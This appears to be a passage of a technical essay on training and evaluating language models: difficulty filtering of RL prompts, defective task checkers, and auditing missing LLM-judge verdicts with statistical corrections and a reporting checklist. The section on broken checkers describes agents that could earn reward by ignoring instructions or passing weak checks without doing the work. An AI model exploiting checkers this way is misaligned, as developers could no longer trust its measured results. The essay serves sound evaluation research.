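The argument is sound at the two extremes, where the distance is zero, but the inequality can fail in between. For *p* = 0.5 and β = 1, the paper's formula gives a distance of 0.120, but the bound is 0.125. The bound is a good approximation when β is large. When β is small, the distance can even be larger for hard prompts. With β = 0.1, it is 6.5 for a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time and 4.3 for one that it solves half the time. The model can therefore learn more from a rarely solved prompt, although it needs many attempts to find a correct answer.

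The experiments support training on problems of medium difficulty. Bae and colleagues trained models of two sizes with different filters and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests.

| Prompts used for training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| All except those with no success | 24.9% | Not tested |
| All except those with no failure | 24.2% | Not tested |
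| Only those with mixed results | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| Only those with 30% to 70% success | 30.1% | 41.8% |

The 28.1% is the average of the paper's five scores, although the paper reports that average as 27.3%. Dropping only the prompts on which every attempt failed did worse than dropping none. The gap is too small to show that dropping those prompts does harm, since a single AIME problem accounts for about half of it. The reward in this experiment also covered format and language, so the model could still have learned something from a group of attempts with no correct answers.

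A model may be able to solve a problem even if every sampled attempt fails. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, every attempt will fail in 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of 16. Bae and colleagues filter during training and leave every prompt in the pool, so the model can try a problem again later, when it may have improved or may succeed by chance. A developer who runs the same check once and deletes the prompts with no successes permanently removes those problems from training.

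The share of wasted groups depends on the task. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to fix software bugs, with eight attempts per task. In 43.8% of groups, all eight attempts had the same outcome. That figure includes groups in which every attempt succeeded, so the share with only failures is lower, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

Their method grades unfinished work so that it can train on some of these groups. It stops each attempt after 40 steps and has an AI judge score it against criteria written for the task, such as whether the agent has found the cause of the bug. The scores differed enough to train on in 83.3% of the groups whose final outcomes were all the same. The resulting model fixed 51.6% of test bugs, compared with 49.7% after ordinary training on complete attempts and 44.5% before training. Training on the first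 40 steps with ordinary test results as the reward gave 49.8%, so the shorter attempts alone don't explain the gain. The gain is small, and the published margins of error don't cover the variation between training runs.

The judge's scores are a noisy substitute for test results. When one attempt succeeded and another failed, the judge ranked the successful one higher only 61% of the time. Its scores also depend on how much of the attempt it is given. For one set of 500 attempts, the average score rose from 0.43 after 10 steps to 0.85 after 100, although the final outcomes were the same. Yao, Zeng and colleagues therefore compare only attempts that stop at the same step. Their method could not simply fill in the three missing grades in the eight-response example, because that would mean comparing unfinished responses with finished ones.

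Dropping a group with no successes doesn't itself change what the model learns, because the group would have had no effect on training anyway. But the model still lacks the training signal it would need to learn to solve those problems. More attempts, partial credit or an easier version of the task might provide that signal, but a developer who sees only the remaining prompts has little reason to try them. The training reward won't reveal the gap either, because the filter keeps problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

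A model may still learn to solve the kinds of problem that the filter removes by picking up the missing skill from easier problems. Liu and colleagues found that their trained model could solve over ten more problems on each of two versions of LiveCodeBench, including hard ones that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts.

### When the checker is broken

Every attempt in a group can also fail because the checker rejects correct work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. The instructions ask for the full address, but the checker rejects it and accepts "listen 8080;". If every agent follows the instructions, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. Agents that write the shorter form can earn a reward for ignoring the instructions.

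GPT-5.4 inspected the instructions, checker and files of about 14,400 computer tasks from TMax, a public collection for training agents. It flagged more than 60% as defective. The most common problem, in about 40% of all tasks, was a checker so weak that an agent could pass without doing the work. For example, one task was to write a script that generates a report, but the checker never ran the script and only looked for certain lines in the report.

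The case for removing such tasks is stronger than for removing hard ones, because a wrong reward can make a model worse. In *Is it RL or Data?*, training with rewards for correct answers raised a model's accuracy from 67.3% to 78.7%, while training with random rewards lowered it to 47.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is very large. A broken checker is rarely as bad as a random one, but it can be more harmful in one respect, because it may reward the same shortcut every time.

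After removing the flagged tasks, Yao, Pang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt each remaining task twice and removed those it failed both times. This left about 3,500 tasks, less than 30% of the original collection. They trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on these tasks and compared them with models trained on the full collection. On average, training on the smaller set improved scores by about twice as much on one test of terminal agents and by 30% more on another.

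This is good evidence that the filter as a whole helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of broken checkers. The second step removed roughly a third of the tasks that had passed inspection because they were too hard or didn't work with the researchers' software. Easier tasks could therefore explain part of the gain. The scores for the full collection also come from an earlier paper that used a somewhat different training setup.

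The inspection was imperfect. On a sample of 120 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 independently found a defect in 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had flagged, but it found no defect in only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had passed. The filter therefore seems fairly reliable when it removes a task and much less reliable when it keeps one, so many of the 3,500 remaining tasks may still have faulty checkers.

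## How to audit what the judge did not cover

An audit of missing verdicts has to start before the judge runs, because calculating coverage requires knowing which cases should have received a verdict. Most of the steps are cheap, but having people grade some of the unscored cases is expensive. The example of the thousand answers shows when it is worth the money. There, 75.3% of the 860 scored answers were correct, compared with 72% of all 1,000.

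### Before and during the run

The first step is to fix the list of eligible cases and any rules for excluding some. Otherwise, someone preparing the data can drop a case too long for the judge, and it will never count as missing. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested whether judges invent a preference between two identical answers. They chose 102 benchmark items by a fixed rule before calling any judge, and replaced none afterwards. Replacing each unscorable item with a scorable one would have kept the total at 102 and hidden the selection.

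They also define a judge as the combination of the model, the prompt template, the grading instructions, the settings for generating text, the program that reads the output and the software that serves the model. If any of these changes, they treat the result as a new judge. This rule is sensible for coverage too, since in *PRIMEAPE* a change of wording alone cut one judge's readable verdicts from 99% to 21%.

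The second step is to log one final outcome for every case: a verdict (including a tie), a refusal, a malformed output, an input over the limit, a system error, or conflicting verdicts. The counts must add up to the number of eligible cases. If there are several judges, each needs its own log. The researcher should also keep the raw replies and the number of attempts, because a better parsing program may later find verdicts that the first one missed.

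Usami and colleagues decided in advance to put a judge on hold if more than 1% of its outputs were invalid. One judge chose the right answer in 98% of pairs under one prompt but exceeded the limit, so they excluded it without a retry. However, a small category could lose most of its cases without pushing the overall share of invalid outputs above such a limit.

### Where the gaps are

Next, the researcher reports coverage by answer length, topic, difficulty and the model that wrote the answer. In the example, coverage is 86% overall, but 95% for short answers and 50% for long ones. Difficulty needs a measure that doesn't depend on the judge, such as how long a person takes or how often other models succeed on questions with an answer key. If the judge rates difficulty, the cases it can't score may also lack a difficulty rating.

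These features often overlap. If most of the long cases are also legal cases, two separate tables can't show whether length or topic causes the failures. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, 2023) suggest logistic regression, which estimates how each recorded feature relates to the chance of a missing result. They add that the analysis still rests on assumptions that nobody can fully verify.

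If coverage differs between groups but every group has some scored answers, reweighting can restore each group to its proper share. Short answers make up 80% of the example and long ones 20%, so the reweighted accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%, or 72%. This matches the true accuracy because the unscored answers in each group were correct as often as the scored ones.

Suppose instead that only 20% of the unscored long answers were correct. The true accuracy would then be 70%, but the scored answers would be the same, so reweighting would still give 72%. The method assumes that length explains every difference between scored and unscored answers.

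### Grading a sample by hand

The fourth step is to calculate worst-case bounds, which are 64.8% and 78.8% here. A developer who only needs to know whether accuracy exceeds 60% can stop there, but one who needs to know whether it exceeds 70% has to find out more about the 140 unscored answers.

The fifth step is therefore to draw a random sample of the unscored cases and have people grade them. Suppose they grade 50 of the 140 and find 26 correct, or 52%. The estimate for all 1,000 answers is

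**(648 + 140 × 0.52) ÷ 1,000 = 72.1%**

The usual 95% margin of error for accuracy on the unscored answers is about 14 points either way. Because these answers are only 14% of the total, the margin for overall accuracy is about 2 points, or 1.6 if the calculation allows for the sample covering more than a third of the unscored answers. Having people grade 50 answers has narrowed the range for overall accuracy from 14 points wide to about 4.

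The sample of unscored answers must be random. Choosing the first 50 in the file, or the 50 that look quickest to grade, would bring back selection bias. The graders should also see some answers that the judge did score, without knowing which are which. The researcher can then check whether people and the judge apply the same standard.

The 2-point margin applies to these 1,000 answers. To estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, the researcher must also allow for the limited number of questions, which raises the margin to about 3 points. Grading more of the unscored answers would barely reduce it.

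The table compares the methods in the two versions of the example. Its last row uses the expected number of correct answers in a sample of 50.

| | 40% of unscored long answers correct | 20% of unscored long answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Scored answers only | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Reweighted by length | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Worst-case bounds | 64.8% to 78.8% | 64.8% to 78.8% |
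| Sample of unscored answers | 72.0%, ±2 points | 70.0%, ±2 points |

Only the last method distinguishes the two versions, and with 50 grades it does so barely.

### Does the conclusion survive?

The last step is to recheck the claim the scores were meant to support. In the example, the first model appeared to beat the second by 75.3% to 74%. After the hand grading, the first model's estimate is 72.1% and the top of its range is about 74%, so there is no longer any reason to think it is better.

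Finding out whether the second model is better takes a little more grading. It has 50 unscored answers. If people grade them all and find 37 correct, its accuracy is exactly 74%, a lead of 1.9 points. That is about the same as the margin of error for the first model. Grading the first model's remaining 90 answers would settle which model did better on this test, but a lead of two points on 1,000 questions could still be due to the choice of questions.

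A researcher comparing several models can also restrict the analysis to cases that have a verdict for every model, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did. This makes the comparison fairer, but the researcher still needs to sample the excluded cases.

An audit of training data has no single score to correct, but a developer can still compare how often the judge labelled each kind of preference pair and have people label a random sample of the pairs it left unlabelled. Fifty labels are too few to teach a model much, but they can serve as a test set. If the trained reward model ranks those pairs about as accurately as pairs the judge could label, the missing labels probably did little harm.

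### Combining AI and human ratings

The hand-graded sample is a simple case of a two-stage design. Kim (2026) proposes such designs in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The AI judge rates every case, and people then rate a random subsample, to estimate what people would have said about all the cases. Kim proposes this as a replacement for the common practice in which researchers compare an AI judge with experts on a convenient set of cases, find that agreement is high enough, and then rely on the judge alone and discard the expert ratings.

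The design uses a doubly robust estimator. For an average score, it takes this form:

**estimate = mean prediction for all cases + (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of (human rating − prediction) ÷ π**

*N* is the number of cases, the sum covers those that people rated, and π is a case's chance of being in the subsample. The first term uses the predictions, and the second corrects them using the human ratings. The estimator is valid if either the predictions or the values of π are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. In a planned study the researcher chooses π, so the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are poor.

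Kim assumes that every case has an AI rating. The design can still include cases without one if the researcher gives them a cruder prediction and their own value of π. In the example, the prediction can be based on length, with 80% for each of the 40 unscored short answers and 40% for each of the 100 long ones, which gives 72 correct answers in total. If the 50 hand-graded answers include 14 short and 36 long ones, the predictions imply 25.6 correct answers among them. The human graders find 26. Each graded answer represents 2.8 unscored ones, so the difference of 0.4 scales up to 1.1. The estimate is (648 + 72 + 1.1) ÷ 1,000, or 72.1%.

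If only 20% of the unscored long answers were correct, people would find about 18 correct answers instead of 26. The correction would then be −7.6 × 2.8, or about −21, and the estimate would fall to 69.9%. The human grades would correct the error that the badly wrong length-based predictions introduced into the estimate.

This calculation treats the judge's 860 verdicts as correct. AI judges make mistakes, so the researcher should also have people grade a sample of the scored answers and apply the same correction to them.

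Kim also derives how many human ratings a study needs. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. To match the precision of *n*\* human ratings with AI ratings for *N* cases, the number of human ratings required is

***n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) ÷ (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)**

Suppose the goal is the precision that 200 human ratings alone would give, and *R*² is 0.7. Then 92 human ratings are enough if the AI judge rates 400 cases, and 65 are enough if it rates 2,000. The number of human ratings needed can't fall below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7), however many cases the AI judge rates. If *R*² is only 0.1, the AI ratings replace almost no human ratings.

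The same reasoning favours collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. Kim gives an example with 500 cases for which *R*² is 0.8 and 500 for which it is 0.3. The most efficient design needs 94 human ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, while a poor split needs 195 for the same precision. But the best split usually needs only slightly fewer ratings than sampling both groups at the same rate. The reduction is at most 12.9% in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when the groups are fairly similar. This reasoning also supports sampling unscored cases at a high rate, because they have no verdict from which to predict the human rating. In the thousand answers, length predicts only about 13% of the variation among the unscored ones, so using it narrows the margin of error by just 7%.

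*R*² has to come from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few human ratings. Kim suggests planning with a low value. The design also assumes that human ratings are correct and that people rate every case selected for them. But people can decline cases too, and in *PRIMEAPE* the annotators rejected 10% of the pairs they received. Such rejections need their own line in the log.

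### Why correcting the judge's errors is not enough

Correcting a judge's mistakes is a separate problem, although it also requires human labels. The method of Lee and colleagues starts with a calibration set, in which each case has both a judge's verdict and a human label. From it, they estimate the share of correct answers that the judge passes, *q*₁, and the share of wrong answers that it fails, *q*₀. If the judge passes a share *p* of the test answers, the corrected accuracy is

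**(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)**

A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones would pass 73.2% of all 1,000 answers. The formula then gives (0.732 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 72%. If the judge grades only the usual 860, it passes 75.2% of them, and the formula gives 75.3%, which is the true accuracy of the scored answers. The correction removes the effect of the judge's mistakes but not the selection bias.

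The formula can handle missing verdicts if the calibration set includes cases that the judge failed to score. Suppose again that every verdict is correct. The judge passes 648 of the 720 correct answers and leaves the other 72 unscored. If unscored answers count as not passed, *q*₁ is 90%, *q*₀ is 100%, and 64.8% of the full thousand pass. Dividing 64.8% by 0.9 gives 72%.

This correction works only if the judge fails at the same rates on the calibration set as on the test set. If the calibration set were built from short answers, *q*₁ would be 95% and the corrected accuracy would be 68.2%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 75.3%. Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption about the judge's mistakes, and suggest separate corrections for short and long responses if length affects those mistakes. Their method allows the share of correct answers to differ between the two sets, a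 difference that would bias many other methods.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. In a test on chatbot comparisons, Lee and colleagues used 10% of the human-labelled pairs for calibration, and the 95% intervals for the six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, both must exceed about 85% before a corrected judge can give a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. None of the judges that Lee and colleagues evaluated was accurate enough for this.

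*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss of precision by limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, in exchange for a small bias. The method's average squared error was up to 9% lower than that of simpler methods, and up to 30% lower than that of the best alternative when it made separate estimates for different levels of the judge's confidence. But it also assumes the judge gives a verdict on every case, so it can't correct for missing verdicts by itself.

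### What to do with a failed case

Before choosing a remedy, a researcher should check whether the judge gave a verdict that the program could not read. In *Beyond Consensus*, better matching of existing outputs cut the majority vote's largest error by ten points. If the judge gave no verdict, there are five main options.

| Remedy | Cost | Bias it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same judge | One or more extra calls | Readable replies may favour one verdict |
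| Use a second AI judge | Extra calls, plus some cases that both judges grade | A stricter or more lenient judge grades the difficult cases |
| Send the case to a person | Highest, especially for expert work | People may apply a different standard or decline some cases |
| Count it as a failure | None | The score is too low if the grader was at fault |
| Drop it and disclose the loss | None | The original selection bias remains |

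Retrying is clearly right after a dropped connection but riskier after a refusal. Suppose a judge would label a harmful response "harmful" 90% of the time and "harmless" 10% of the time, and a filter blocks 80% of the "harmful" replies. Of every 100 calls, 18 return "harmful" and 10 return "harmless". If the researcher retries until a verdict arrives, coverage reaches 100%, but 36% of the verdicts will be "harmless" instead of 10%. The researcher should therefore log how many attempts each verdict took.

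A second judge without such a filter avoids this problem. But if it grades the 140 unscored answers and passes 10 percentage points more of them than the first judge would have, the overall score rises by 1.4 points. The researcher can measure the difference in pass rates by having both judges grade a random sample of the cases the first one scored. In a panel, a voting rule such as the minority veto can sometimes make a replacement judge unnecessary.

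Sending every case the judge failed to score to a person is the most reliable option, but it may be impractical. The expert comparisons in GDPval took over an hour each, so 140 of them would take over 140 hours. A random sample of 50 would take about a third as long.

Counting an unscored case as a failure is appropriate only when the tested model caused the problem. Dropping the case and disclosing the loss is acceptable when coverage is very high or the bounds already support the conclusion.

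### Judges that choose to abstain

A judge can also be designed to abstain when its confidence is too low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes such a system, which offers a statistical guarantee. A cheap judge first compares two responses. If its confidence is too low, a stronger judge takes over, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

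To measure confidence, the researchers prompt the judge several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer. They then use a few hundred human-labelled pairs to set the minimum confidence for accepting a judgment. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step, as long as a cautious estimate of how often the judge disagrees with people stays below the user's limit.

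The system is guaranteed, with high probability, to agree with people at least as often as the user requires on the pairs it evaluates. On a set of real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, GPT-4 reached 78.5% without abstaining. The full system averaged 85.8% and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs, but it evaluated only 63.2% of the pairs. With a target of 90% on a set of summaries, it evaluated 55.7%.

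The guarantee does not cover the pairs on which the system abstains, and those pairs differ from the ones it evaluates. Jung and colleagues took a set of paired chatbot responses and collected three to five human judgements on each pair. On average, 90.2% of the judgements matched the majority for pairs that the system evaluated, compared with 81.5% for pairs on which it abstained. The two groups did not differ significantly in the relative length of the responses or in how much their wording overlapped. So the system mostly abstains for a good reason, since people also disagree more about those pairs.

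The evaluated pairs are therefore a poor basis for an overall win rate. Suppose a model wins 70% of the evaluated pairs and 50% of the rest. At 63.2% coverage, its true win rate is 62.6%, so reporting 70% would overstate it by more than seven points, even if every verdict were right. The guarantee is also an average over all evaluated pairs, so agreement on a particular topic could be well below the target.

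Escalation works best if a person makes the final judgment. Subramanian's 2026 test sent 17% of cases from a cheap judge to a stronger one, but it relied on AI verdicts for every case. A developer who uses a system like the one in *Trust or Escalate* could have people label a random sample of the abstained pairs, then combine the results for judged and abstained pairs in proportion to the size of each group. People can label a sample of refusals and malformed outputs in the same way, since there is no reason for confidence when a judge returns no verdict.

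### How medicine handles inconclusive tests

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Some scans are too blurred to read, and some blood results fall between healthy and ill. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) distinguish invalid results, such as the blurred scan, where the test did not work, from valid ones, such as the borderline blood result, where the test worked and repeating it should give the same answer. For an AI judge, a malformed output resembles the blurred scan and a tie resembles the borderline blood result.

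An invalid result can still be informative. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which doctors' ability to read the image was related to the weight of the patient's valve, which rises as calcium builds up. The failures were therefore not entirely due to chance. A judge's refusals can likewise be related to the response it has to grade.

Shinkins and colleagues' main example is a scan for bladder cancer. Of 747 scans, five failed for technical reasons unrelated to the disease, and the original researchers reported these and left them out. Another 111, or 15%, were valid but inconclusive. Without those 111, 99% of the positive results were real cancers. But doctors would still have to examine the patients with inconclusive scans, just as they would after a positive scan. If the inconclusive scans are therefore counted as positive, only 58% of positive results were real cancers.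 Shinkins and colleagues recommend choosing the analysis that matches how doctors will use the test in practice. The same principle can be used to decide how to count an AI judge's refusals.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) turned such advice into a 30-item reporting standard. Researchers must state how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, show the flow of participants in a diagram, and cross-tabulate the test's results with those of the best available method. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, the official explanation of one item, encourages authors to report how often such results occurred and why, and describes worst-case and best-case calculations. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with a separate row for indeterminate results and the conservative rule of counting each one as an error.

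Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this conservative rule gives a useful lower limit but a biased estimate. To get a better estimate, medical researchers can often fill in the extra row, because they have a definitive diagnosis even for patients whose test was inconclusive. AI evaluators usually have no human grade for an unscored answer, but they can estimate the row from the hand-graded sample. In the example, the estimate is that about 73 of the 140 unscored answers were correct and 67 were wrong.

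The medical precedent also shows that publishing a checklist does not ensure that researchers follow it. An earlier version of STARD appeared in 2003, yet when Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies, only 35% of the studies had reported inconclusive results adequately. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined a later sample of 114 studies, published in one radiology journal in 2015 and 2019, and found that fewer than 20% explained how they had handled indeterminate results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted the standard for medical AI.

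Coverage is easier to report with AI evaluators because software runs the whole process. The software can print the number of scored and unscored cases beside every average, as Menezes and colleagues' reports now do, so disclosure doesn't depend on an author remembering it.

### A reporting checklist

- The number of eligible cases, and when and how the researchers chose them
- The exact judge, including its prompt, settings, length limits and the program that reads its output
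- The number of cases with each outcome, adding up to the number of eligible cases
- Coverage by length, topic, difficulty and source model
- The rule for retries, ties, conflicting verdicts and replacement judges, and whether the researchers set it before seeing the results
- The result for scored cases, with worst-case bounds for all eligible cases
- The number of unscored cases that people graded, how the researchers selected them, and the resulting estimate with its margin of error
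- The human labels behind any correction for judge errors, and whether they include cases without a verdict
- Whether the main conclusion changes under any of these calculations
- Where readers can find the unscored cases and the judge's raw replies
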